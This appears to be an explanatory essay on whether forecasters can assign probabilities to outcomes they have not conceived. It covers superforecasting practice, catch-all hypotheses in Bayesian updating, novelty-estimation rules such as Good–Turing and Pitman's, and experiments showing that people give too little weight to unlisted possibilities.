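# Unawareness and superforecasting: can forecasters assign probabilities to outcomes they have not conceived?

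## What does it mean to be unaware of an outcome, and what do superforecasters do?

In October 2021, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, made predictions about 2022 that *The Economist* later reviewed. They were right about the French and Brazilian elections, the American midterms, and when the world would reach 12 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine, which they expected around the middle of the year. They did not forecast Omicron, the variant that scientists in southern Africa reported that November. Although anyone following the pandemic could have predicted new variants, the forecasters could not have listed Omicron specifically because nobody had yet described it.

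To forecast with probabilities, a forecaster divides 100% among a list of possible outcomes. Any outcome missing from the list gets no probability unless she reserves some for "something else". Statisticians call the full list the sample space, and Smithson and Shou, in *How Big Is (Sample) Space?*, point out that standard probability theory takes it as given. People who forecast wars, epidemics or new technologies can't assume their list is complete. Whether they can still assign usable probabilities to outcomes they have not thought of depends a good deal on how those probabilities will be used.

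### Two forms of unawareness

A person is unaware of a possibility if it has never occurred to her, or if she has it in mind only under a description too broad to evaluate. The second condition is called coarse awareness. In October 2021, "a new variant" was a coarse possibility because it covered strains both milder and far deadlier than Delta, including some that vaccines would stop and some that they would not. "AI takes over" is another, and it covers outcomes that differ at least as widely. Whether a description is too coarse depends on the question. "A new variant" is precise enough for forecasting whether health authorities will name another one by spring, but nearly useless for forecasting how many hospital beds a country will need in January.

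Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler who does not know which face of a die will come up still knows all six faces. Economists traditionally separate "risk", where every outcome has a probability, from "uncertainty", where the probabilities are vague or unknown. Smithson (2022), in *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, notes that both ideas assume the decision maker knows every possible outcome. He gives the example of governments that based Covid lockdown decisions on the known strains, as if there were no others, though an unidentified strain might already have been spreading.

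Forecasters can be aware of an outcome that has no precedent. A war with North Korea and a Greek exit from the eurozone have no good class of past cases, but Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, hold that people can still express a belief about how likely such events are, given the evidence they have. They can do so because everyone knows what the event would be.

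### Three tasks that look like one

In October 2012 the organisers of an American forecasting tournament asked forecasters how likely it was that French or Swiss investigators would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who had died eight years before. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, list its closing date as 5 November 2013. The investigators did find polonium. The psychologist Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls that some participants with strong political views read the question as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best superforecasters thought through the various ways polonium could have got into the body, including an Israeli assassination, and ended on the higher side of "maybe".

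The tournament's question had only two possible outcomes, "polonium found" and "polonium not found", so the forecaster's list of outcomes is complete even though her list of routes to them is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives 20% to a poisoning by Israel that the investigators detect, 10% to a poisoning by a Palestinian rival and 10% to later contamination of the remains. If she suspects that she has missed a route, she can add 5% and answer 45%. She need not know what the missing route is, because it would lead to the same laboratory result as the others and her forecast would count it. (Unlisted routes can also lead to "not found", so the adjustment is not always upward.) Some question writers built this into their wording. Moore and colleagues also record a question from November 2011 on whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign as Italy's prime minister, lose a vote "OR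 otherwise vacate office" before the new year. The quoted words cover any other way of leaving office, including ones nobody had thought of.

If the question is instead how the polonium got there, the forecaster can list Israel, a rival and contamination, but the list is complete only if it ends with a catch-all, "something else". She has to give a single probability to all the explanations she has not thought of, and this time no laboratory result groups them with the ones she has. She might estimate that probability from how often similar lists have missed the truth, but she cannot examine the missing explanations one by one. The size of the catch-all also depends on her as much as on the world, since it shrinks each time she thinks of another explanation and adds it to the list.

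A forecaster cannot assign a probability to a particular explanation inside the catch-all that nobody has thought of. She would have to describe the explanation first, and it would then be an ordinary entry. Being unaware of an explanation differs from thinking it very improbable, because even "one in a million" is the probability of a definite claim. In October 2021, people could have given odds on some new variant appearing by the end of the year, but they could not have given any odds on Omicron specifically.

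Most disputes about forecasting the unknown confuse these tasks. Superforecasters do well on named events that could come about in ways they never listed, and some people conclude that they can handle the unimagined. But that success does not settle how much probability a catch-all should get. Nobody can give odds on a particular thing that nobody has conceived, but it does not follow, as others conclude, that a forecast of a named event is worthless.

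### How a superforecaster works

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, picked the most accurate 2% each year and grouped them into online teams for the next.

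Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes how superforecasters approach a question. Where it helps, they split the question into smaller ones that they can answer more rigorously. They then take the outside view, which means finding a class of comparable past cases and checking how often the event occurred in it (the base rate). Next they take the inside view, adjusting their estimate cautiously for the particulars of the case. They look for other people's opinions, both on the smaller questions and on how to divide the original one, and repeat the process until it stops helping. They combine several models, comparison classes and opinions to reach a final estimate.

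The 2014 Scottish independence referendum is a good example of the habit. The polls were fairly close and the London bookmakers were approaching even odds, but by Tetlock's account the superforecasters stayed at about 15% for independence. He explains their advantage by pointing to some record of voters turning cautious before votes of this kind, most famously in Quebec. When one poll showed a majority for secession, the superforecasters went up to about 30%, then quickly came back down when the other polls disagreed. Most of their revisions are much smaller. Tetlock's example of the ordinary pace is a candidate's chances moving from 60% to 58% to 57% to 63% as the news comes in.

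A base rate accounts for routes the forecaster has not listed, as long as the new case is similar to the old ones. If, say, 10 in 100 prime ministers in comparable trouble leave office within three months, that count includes departures caused by scandals, illnesses, coups and things she would never have thought of. If she instead splits the question into routes and adds up their probabilities, she leaves out any route she didn't write down.

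Kokotajlo noticed a related error in his own forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, while answering a series of questions that each asked about human extinction from a different cause. His probabilities were on track to add up to more than 100%, and he had to lower them all to make room for the last few causes on the list. He writes that if he had not gone through the whole list, he would have had unjustifiably high confidence in the few causes he had considered.

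Pooling also helps, since one team member may know of a route that another has missed. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo in an interview that teams commonly appoint a "red team" on their forums to find arguments against whatever the consensus seems to be. But pooling cannot supply a possibility that no member has thought of.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% should happen. A single forecast can't establish this, and if an event she gave 70% doesn't happen, that doesn't prove she made a mistake. A good forecaster also needs discrimination, the skill of giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone without it can still be perfectly calibrated. Tetlock gives the example of a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40%,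 and whose events happen 60% or 40% of the time, which he considers not very interesting.

The Brier score takes account of both. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecast and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

(p − o)²

which runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The original version adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". With two possible answers these errors are equal, so every figure doubles and the scale runs from 0 to 2. The IARPA tournament used the original version, and a reader who does not know which scale a figure is on can easily be out by a factor of two.

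| Forecast | Event | Score, 0-to-1 scale | Score, 0-to-2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | happens | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70% | does not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 70% every time | happens 70% of the time | 0.21 on average | 0.42 on average |
| 50% every time | happens or not | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The average in the third row is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49. So a forecaster who says 70% and is right 70% of the time does only slightly better than one who answers 50% to everything. A forecaster who says 93% and is right 93% of the time would score about 0.13 on the 0-to-2 scale, which Kokotajlo puts very close to the best superforecasters. He gives 0.53 as the score for assigning equal probabilities to all possible answers in the tournament's second year, which is a little worse than 0.50 because some questions had more than two possible answers.

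This rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The rule also works for a catch-all, provided someone can later decide whether the truth was on the list. It can't be applied to an outcome nobody has described, because the forecaster has no p to enter for it.

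### Where the debate comes from

The economist G. L. S. Shackle, writing in the mid-twentieth century, held that some decisions change what is possible, so nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand. The unknown scenarios would have to go into what he called a "residual hypothesis", and nobody could know what probability to give it.

Later economists built formal models of awareness growth, the change in a person's list of possible outcomes when she conceives of something new or splits an old entry. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a new entry should leave the ratios between the old entries' probabilities unchanged. In Smithson's illustration, strains A and B of a virus account for 40% and 60% of cases. If a new strain C then accounts for half of all cases, A and B should fall to 20% and 30%. He also gives a counterexample: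 if recovering from C protects people better against B than against A, the arrival of C will raise A relative to B. Even where the rule holds, it applies only once the new strain has a share, and it doesn't determine how much probability to set aside for that strain beforehand.

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when studying how theories are tested. To judge how probable a theory is given the evidence, a scientist has to weigh it against its rivals, including the "catch-all hypothesis" that the truth is some theory nobody has yet proposed. It is hard to say what evidence we should expect if that hypothesis is true.

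Superforecasters came up in a debate about whether people can tell which of their actions make the world better when every consequence counts, however remote. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that both forms of unawareness undermine such judgments. In a passage headed "Unawareness and superforecasting", he replies to Gregory Lewis, who had pointed out that geopolitics is also complicated, yet forecasters beat chance at it without tracing every causal path.

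## Can "something else" be given a probability?

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that scientists weighing rival hypotheses should include a catch-all hypothesis. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) connect his proposal to Cromwell's rule, which says that only logical truths and falsehoods should get a probability of one or zero. A scientist whose probabilities for the named hypotheses add up to 100% breaks this rule, because she has given zero probability to every theory she hasn't heard of yet.

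Reserving some probability for the catch-all is easy. If lists like hers have left out the actual outcome about one time in five, 20% is a sensible figure. The difficulty is deciding how new evidence should change that 20%.

### The likelihood nobody can supply

To update on evidence with Bayes' theorem, a forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability (its prior) by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true (its likelihood). She then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the new probabilities, or posteriors.

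In an invented example, an investigator looking into a light aircraft's disappearance gives 0.5 to mechanical failure, 0.3 to bad weather and 0.2 to "something else". She then learns that the aircraft's transponder went silent ten minutes before the last radar contact. She thinks this would happen in 10% of mechanical failures and 2% of weather accidents, so multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05 and 0.006. To do the same for "something else", she needs to know how often a transponder goes silent early when the cause is one she hasn't thought of. If that probability is 0.01, the product is 0.002 and the posterior for "something else" is 0.002/0.058, or about 3%. If it is 0.5, the product is 0.1 and the posterior is 0.1/0.156, or about 64%.

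| Likelihood under "something else" | Mechanical failure | Weather | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 78% |

She can't find the right row by thinking harder about "something else". A catch-all's likelihood is an average over the theories inside it, each weighted by its own probability, and she has neither the theories nor the weights. A hijacking would make early silence likely and a pilot's heart attack would not, but naming these causes removes them from the catch-all. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, describe it as a well-known problem for Bayesians that someone with no idea what a theory is can hardly judge how probable it makes a phenomenon.

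Wenmackers and Romeijn formalize the difficulty by defining a hypothesis by the probabilities it assigns to every possible piece of evidence. Their catch-all contains every such assignment that no known theory produces. Some of these assignments would make the transponder's silence nearly certain, and others would make it nearly impossible. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore represent the catch-all with sets of probabilities instead of a single number. Shimony had advised against giving it a numerical prior.

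The investigator can still compare the two named causes. Mechanical failure is about eight times as probable as weather in every row of the table, because that ratio depends only on those two causes. The statistician G. A. Barnard argued in an exchange with Leonard Savage, published in 1962 and online as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of hypotheses, and that nobody can ever draw one up. Likelihoods don't have to add up to one, so a scientist can use them to compare two named hypotheses without knowing what else might be true.

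The catch-all's posterior also has a ceiling, since no likelihood can exceed 1. If c is the catch-all's prior and L is the sum of the products for the named hypotheses, its posterior is at most

c / (L + c)

For the aircraft, the ceiling is 0.2/0.256, or 78%, which is a weak limit. If the investigator had expected early silence in 90% of mechanical failures, L would be 0.456 and the ceiling would be about 30%. The ceiling on causes she hasn't thought of is lower when one of her named causes made the evidence likely.

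### Why a small catch-all is not a safe one

The catch-all's likelihood can matter a great deal even when its prior is tiny. Fitelson and Thomason show this with an imaginary urn of 10¹⁵ balls and 26 theories about its contents. On theory A, which has a prior of about 0.5, every ball carries the letter A except one, which carries a Z. On theory B, which has a prior of about 0.25, every ball carries a B except one Z. The priors keep halving down the alphabet to about 1.5 in 100 million for theory Z, on which every ball carries a Z.

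Someone who ignores theories X, Y and Z leaves out only about one ten-millionth of the total prior probability. If she then draws a Z, the full calculation lowers the probability of theory A from 0.5 to less than one in a million, because theory Z is now almost certainly true. Her shortened calculation leaves A at about 0.5, because all the theories she kept made drawing a Z equally improbable.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a scientist can ignore unknown theories only if she is certain that none of them explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory made the evidence reasonably probable. They add that often neither condition holds when scientists observe something very surprising. A forecaster can check the second condition. If the news was improbable under every explanation on her list, she should distrust posteriors calculated from that list alone.

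Wenmackers and Romeijn give a more everyday example. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes proper precautions against salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the restaurant does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the restaurant takes precautions and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it doesn't. If she started at even odds, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that it doesn't. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would come out positive.

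Suppose she would have given contaminated strips a prior of only 0.1%. Multiplying that prior by a likelihood of 1 gives 0.001, against about 0.00016 for a careless kitchen with sound strips, so the posterior for contamination is about 86%. Before she thought of the strips, the only sign in her arithmetic that she had missed a hypothesis would have been that even her favoured one made the result very improbable.

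Modellers can avoid the missing likelihood by defining the catch-all differently. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) considers two proposed extensions of the standard model of particle physics, supersymmetry and grand unification. For each piece of evidence that either could explain, it adds a hypothesis that some other viable theory beyond the standard model can explain that evidence. This catch-all contains only theories that fit the evidence, so modellers don't have to guess how well an unknown theory would fit. But they do have to judge how probable it is that such a theory exists, which is hard for much the same reason.

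### Counting new species

Naturalists face a similar question and can often answer it with a number. Suppose a naturalist has trapped 200 moths and wants to know the chance that the next one will be a species she hasn't caught before. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, that divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If she has caught 12 species exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

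The reason is that any of the 200 moths could have arrived last. That moth would have been a new species only if no other moth in the collection shared its species, which is true of 12 of the 200. If the next moth comes from the same population in the same way, its chance of being a new species should also be about 12 in 200. The estimate is rough when the collection is small. If every species has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, which should not be taken literally.

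Other rules start from a prior belief about novelty and revise it as the observations come in. Augustus De Morgan proposed what is probably the oldest in 1838. After T observations, his chance of a new kind is 1/(T + 1), so it falls steadily whatever turns up. In 1972 Warren Ewens, working on population genetics, generalised this to θ/(T + θ), where a larger θ means a stronger initial expectation of novelty. Jim Pitman added a second parameter, α, in 1995. If k is the number of kinds seen so far, Pitman's rule is:

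- chance that the next observation is a new kind: (αk + θ) / (T + θ)
- chance that it is a particular kind already seen n times: (n − α) / (T + θ)

Setting α to 0 gives Ewens's rule, and setting θ to 1 as well gives De Morgan's. The table applies the rules to the moths, using illustrative values of θ and α.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance that the next moth is a new species |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 12/200 | 6.0% |
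| De Morgan | 1/201 | 0.5% |
| Ewens, θ = 15 | 15/215 | 7.0% |
| Pitman, θ = 6, α = 0.3 | (0.3 × 40 + 6)/206 | 8.7% |

De Morgan's figure is far below the others, and the collection is a reason to reject it. His rule predicts only about six species in 200 catches. Ewens's rule with θ = 15 predicts about 40, which is what the naturalist found. Forecasters first choose the parameters by judgment, but data can show that some choices are bad.

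Ewens's and Pitman's rules also differ in how one discovery affects the chance of another. Under Ewens's rule, the chance that the 202nd moth is new is 15/216, whether or not the 201st was. Under Pitman's, it is 8.8% if the 201st was new and 8.7% if it wasn't, because the rule treats each discovery as a sign of more to come.

### A chance of novelty without its content

These rules give a probability to "a new species" but not to any particular new species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how a rational person can assign the first probability without the second. His decision maker draws objects one at a time and can't conceive of any of them beforehand. But she knows before drawing anything that the second object will either match the first or be new, and that the third will either match an earlier one or be new. She can bet on such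 patterns of repeats without knowing what any of the objects are like, and anyone watching can later settle the bet.

To assign probabilities to patterns, Schipper uses a condition called partition exchangeability, under which a pattern's probability depends only on the sizes of its groups and not on the order of arrival. If three draws produce one pair and one single object, the pair may be the first and second draws, the second and third, or the first and third. The forecaster must consider all three orders equally probable. The condition is reasonable if every draw happens in the same way.

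Schipper adds three more conditions. The observer rules out no pattern in advance. Her probability of redrawing a known object depends only on how often it has appeared and the number of draws so far. Her probability of drawing a new kind of object depends only on how many kinds have appeared and the number of draws. Schipper proves that her beliefs meet all four conditions exactly when they follow Pitman's rule for some θ and α.

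He also shows how to work out the parameters from a person's choices. After one draw, someone who follows Ewens's rule and values bets at their average payout could be offered £1 if the second object is new, and asked what certain sum she would accept instead. If she says 50p, her θ is 1 and she is following De Morgan. If she says about 94p, her θ is 15. So a person can state a definite probability for a novelty, and other people can check whether her later bets are consistent with it.

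Schipper says that in his model a discovery can't overturn the decision maker's beliefs, because they concern only whether a novelty occurs, not its characteristics. For example, a naturalist who estimates a 7% chance of finding a new moth has learned nothing about its colour or what it eats.

He hopes such rules will be widely used, including by researchers who study risks to civilisation, and mentions Nick Bostrom's picture of human inventions as balls drawn from an urn. How well the rules apply there depends on whether the draws happen under the same conditions. If the naturalist had found all 12 of the species she caught only once in the last fortnight, her Good–Turing estimate would still be 6%, but she would probably suspect that the season had changed and that many more new species would appear. Wars and inventions change the conditions under which the next ones occur, so the order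 in which the surprises came may be the most useful information about them.

A forecaster outside biology also has to decide what counts as a kind. Suppose she sorts 200 departures of prime ministers under broad headings such as defeat, resignation and death, and only one heading has a single case. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next departure will need a new heading is 0.5%. If she instead sorts them by the particular scandal or illness and finds 30 kinds that occurred once, the estimate is 15%. Both estimates may be right, since they are for different events, but "the chance of something new" means little unless she specifies how finely she is sorting.

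### Why conditioning cannot lengthen a list

Once the unfamiliar moth is in the trap, the naturalist can describe it and has to add it to her list. Conditioning, the standard way of revising probabilities, doesn't allow for this. To condition on an event, she drops every possibility in which it didn't happen and scales up the rest until they total 100%. This can remove possibilities but can't add any, and a possibility with zero probability stays at zero when scaled.

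*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example in which the omission is easy to overlook. Someone wants to learn what share of ravens are black and begins by spreading her belief evenly over every share from 0 to 1. Each exact share, including 1, then has a probability of zero, so no number of black ravens can convince her that all ravens are black. If she instead reserves half of her belief for that hypothesis at the start, seeing 100 black ravens in a row raises its probability to about 99%.

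In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a more thorough remedy, starting with a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Each of these hypotheses would have some probability from the beginning, so none would be new. This solves the problem for an ideal reasoner, but nobody can carry out the full calculation. An investigator who has never thought of hijacking has no way to find the probability she should have given it.

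The food inspector also faces what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour identified in 1980. Her only reason to suspect the strips is the five positive tests, but she had already taken those tests into account when she thought of the strips, so conditioning on them again changes nothing. She has to work out what she would have believed if the new hypothesis had been on the list from the start, as in the calculation that gave 86%.

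### Keeping the old ratios

Under reverse Bayesianism, Karni and Vierø's rule of fixed ratios, she would scale down the old probabilities by the same factor to make room for the new one, because conceiving of a new cause is no reason to change her mind about the relative likelihood of the others. Wenmackers and Romeijn adopt a similar rule for scientific hypotheses. Schipper finds that the De Morgan, Ewens and Pitman rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, although partition exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee it.

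Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have since questioned whether the ratios should always stay fixed, and the food inspector's case shows one reason for doubt. Before she considers that the strips might be contaminated, the odds are 3.2 million to one in favour of the kitchen being careless. Afterwards she gives 86% to contaminated strips, and if the strips are contaminated, her tests are no evidence about the kitchen, so careful and careless are equally probable again. Overall, the kitchen now has about a 43% chance of being careful and a 57% chance of being careless, which reduces the odds that it is careless to about four to three.

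Wenmackers and Romeijn can defend their rule here, because it preserves the ratio between more specific hypotheses. The ratio between "careful kitchen, sound strips" and "careless kitchen, sound strips" is still 3.2 million to one. But the inspector wouldn't have mentioned sound strips if asked what she was considering, because it hadn't occurred to her that the strips could be faulty. She can apply the rule correctly only once she knows which hidden assumptions her old hypotheses contained, and often she learns this only when the new possibility occurs to her.

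A new possibility can also bear on just one of the old hypotheses. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) describes a patient who may have disease A, B or C and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that new research has found two variants of C, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on "A, B or C1", because he had never heard of C1 and had no probability for it. But the news counts against C and doesn't separate A from B, so he should lower C relative to the other two and keep the ratio of A to B fixed. If he splits C's 1/4 evenly between the variants and then removes C2, he gets 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C, up from twice.

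Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, handles the case in two steps. The patient first extends his old probabilities to the finer list, so that the probabilities of C1 and C2 add up to the one he gave C. He then conditions on the news in the usual way. If the news rules out no part of two old possibilities, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If it rules out part of only one, the probability of that one relative to the other can fall but not rise.

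The rule doesn't determine how the patient should split C. If he thinks C2 is rare and gives it 5 of C's 25 percentage points, A ends up at about 53% instead of 57%. Depending on the split, A can end up anywhere from 50% to 67%. Some discoveries rule out part of every old possibility. Piermont compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift. In these cases his rule allows almost any revision, except that anything that had zero probability before must stay at zero.

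### Where the new entry's share comes from

If the list already has a catch-all, that is the obvious source of probability for a new hypothesis. The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, which leaves the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. Suppose the aircraft investigator goes back to her original 50%, 30% and 20%, then thinks of hijacking and assigns it 10%. She can take all of it from "something else", or she can leave "something else" at 20% and scale down the causes she had already named.

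| | Mechanical failure | Weather | Hijacking | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 30% | not listed | 20% |
| Taken from the catch-all | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Taken from the named causes | 43.75% | 26.25% | 10% | 20% |

Mechanical failure and weather keep their ratio of 5 to 3 either way, so reverse Bayesianism is consistent with both options. Piermont's rule supports taking hijacking's probability from the catch-all, because under that rule a possibility can lose probability only if the evidence rules out part of it, and thinking of hijacking rules out nothing.

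Earman himself was dissatisfied with shaving. Each new theory takes its probability from what the last one left, so later theories must start with less and less, and he doubted that this could describe a scientific revolution. If each new explanation took half of what remained in the investigator's 20% catch-all, the fourth would start with little more than 1%. She may also feel that missing something as obvious as hijacking shows how poor her list was, which would give her a reason to keep "something else" at 20%, or even raise it.

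Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, allow for all of these reactions. In their earlier model, people always believed their list was complete, so they gave no probability to future surprises. In the later one, a person reserves some probability for consequences she can't yet describe. A discovery may lower that reserve, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the person. They suggest that explorers felt less ignorant as they mapped more of the Earth, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA raised questions nobody had known to ask. In every case, the ratios between the probabilities of fully describable possibilities stay fixed.

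Another approach is to give a newly discovered possibility a range of probabilities at first. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2022), in *Learning under unawareness*, represent beliefs by upper and lower probabilities, which start far apart for such a possibility and move closer together as observations accumulate.

### Putting a value on the unknown

People often have to act before they know what the surprise will be, so they need to judge how much they would mind it as well as how probable it is. Karni and Vierø give the example of two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has foreseen, which they label x, for "none of the above". This gives nine combinations of results. In four of them both results are familiar, and in the other five at least one medicine produces x.

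Karni and Vierø then derive a person's probabilities and her utility for x from the choices she makes. They use only choices that somebody can carry out. This excludes a promise to deliver "whatever unknown consequence turns up", because in four of the nine combinations nothing unknown turns up and there would be nothing to deliver.

In an invented example, a patient assigns a utility of 1 to success and 0 to failure. An old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and has been used long enough that she expects no surprises from it, so its expected utility is 0.6. A new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and has a 10% chance of doing something unforeseen. Its expected utility is 0.7 + 0.1u, where u is her utility for x. If she is indifferent to the unknown and sets u at 0, she takes the new medicine. If she fears the unknown and sets u at −2, the new medicine's expected utility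 is only 0.5, and she stays with the old one even though she believes the new one is more likely to succeed.

The value of u represents the patient's attitude to surprises, not a forecast of how bad the side effect will be. Karni and Vierø interpret a high value as excitement and a low one as fear. Two patients can agree on the 10% and still choose differently without either being wrong about any fact. The 10% is the more useful part of the model for a forecaster, who can state it without describing the side effect.

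### Using these results in a forecast

Forecasting a named event requires little information about the catch-all. If the investigator gives searchers a 60% chance of finding the missing aircraft in the sea after a mechanical failure and 50% after a weather accident, the named causes contribute 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 45%. The unlisted causes add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so her answer must lie between 45% and 65%. She can narrow this range with a base rate of where missing aircraft turn up, which already includes causes she hasn't thought of. The range is never wider than the catch-all's probability, though that probability may be badly wrong after surprising evidence.

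A forecaster who has a record of similar cases, sorted at the level of detail the question requires, can use the Good–Turing estimate or the rules of De Morgan, Ewens and Pitman to put a total probability on "something else". Without such a record she can still state a probability, as Karni and Vierø's patient does, and others can score it later, but the number rests on her judgment. Updating it on evidence about the particular case is harder because she has no likelihood for that evidence under outcomes she hasn't conceived.

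For one particular outcome that nobody has conceived, none of these methods helps. Even extended Bayesianism applies only once someone has described it.

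## Do people leave enough room for what is not on the list?

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how people judge a list with entries missing. They used fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, to show why a car might not start. One version had six branches for problems with the battery, the starter, the ignition system, the fuel system, other parts of the engine, and vandalism. Each branch listed more specific causes, and a seventh branch covered "all other problems".

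One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group saw the tree without three of its main branches, and should have added all the cases from those branches to "all other problems". *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, CIA, 1999) reports that they raised that entry by only half as much as they should have. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first group gave 40 cases to the three branches and 8 to "all other problems". The second group should then have given 48 to "all other problems", but would have given only 28 and spread the other 20 over the branches they could see. People who weren't mechanics fell short by much more.

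"Should have" here means agreeing with the group that saw the full tree, and that group may also have been wrong about cars. The experiment shows that people's estimate for "everything else" depends heavily on what the list includes.

### Support theory

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" is the same event as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description more probable. Spelling out the possibilities, which Tversky and Koehler call "unpacking", can remind people of ones they had overlooked, and it also draws attention to ones they already had in mind.

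In the theory, a person judges hypothesis H against its alternative A by comparing how much support, or evidence, she finds for each:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose a car has three possible faults, one of them a dead battery, and a mechanic gives each a support of 4 when she considers it by name. If someone asks her how likely the battery is, she should answer 4/12, or 33%, because the other two faults have a combined support of 8. But the question mentions those two only as "something else", so she gives them a combined support of, say, 5, and answers 4/9, or 44%. Three such mechanics, each asked about a different fault, would give probabilities adding up to 133%.

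If one mechanic judges "the battery" and another judges "something other than the battery", their answers are 44% and 56%. The theory therefore predicts that judgments of two complementary descriptions will add up to 100%, while separate judgments of three or more possibilities will add up to more.

### Doctors judging their own field

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. They described a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, and told them she had only one condition. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

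The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list saw the same possibilities split into three added diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave them a total of 69%. They also gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% on the short list. All of these doctors had presumably heard of appendicitis, so the difference can't be due to the short list omitting a disease they didn't know.

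But forgetting doesn't explain everything. Redelmeier and colleagues also told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and asked each about one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
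| Total | 164% |

A physician judging whether the man will live for ten years knows that he might die sooner, but she gives the alternatives too little weight because the question doesn't spell them out. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the answers with published survival figures and found that every group had overestimated the outcome it was judging.

One objection is that people may take a question about an outcome as a hint that it is fairly likely. To test whether people inflate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes,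 so they had little reason to take their own question as a hint.

The wording can also change what people do. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, a chronic immune disease, who had a fever and a headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it named sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32% did.

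### How well the finding holds up

Later experiments confirm that people assign too little probability to "all other problems", but they differ on why. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the list they are given. The main reason was that the missing causes don't come to mind easily enough. Uncertainty about where causes belong sometimes made the problem worse. If the battery branch is missing, for example, a mechanic might reasonably count a flat battery as a starter problem, so some of the shortfall may come from how people sort causes.

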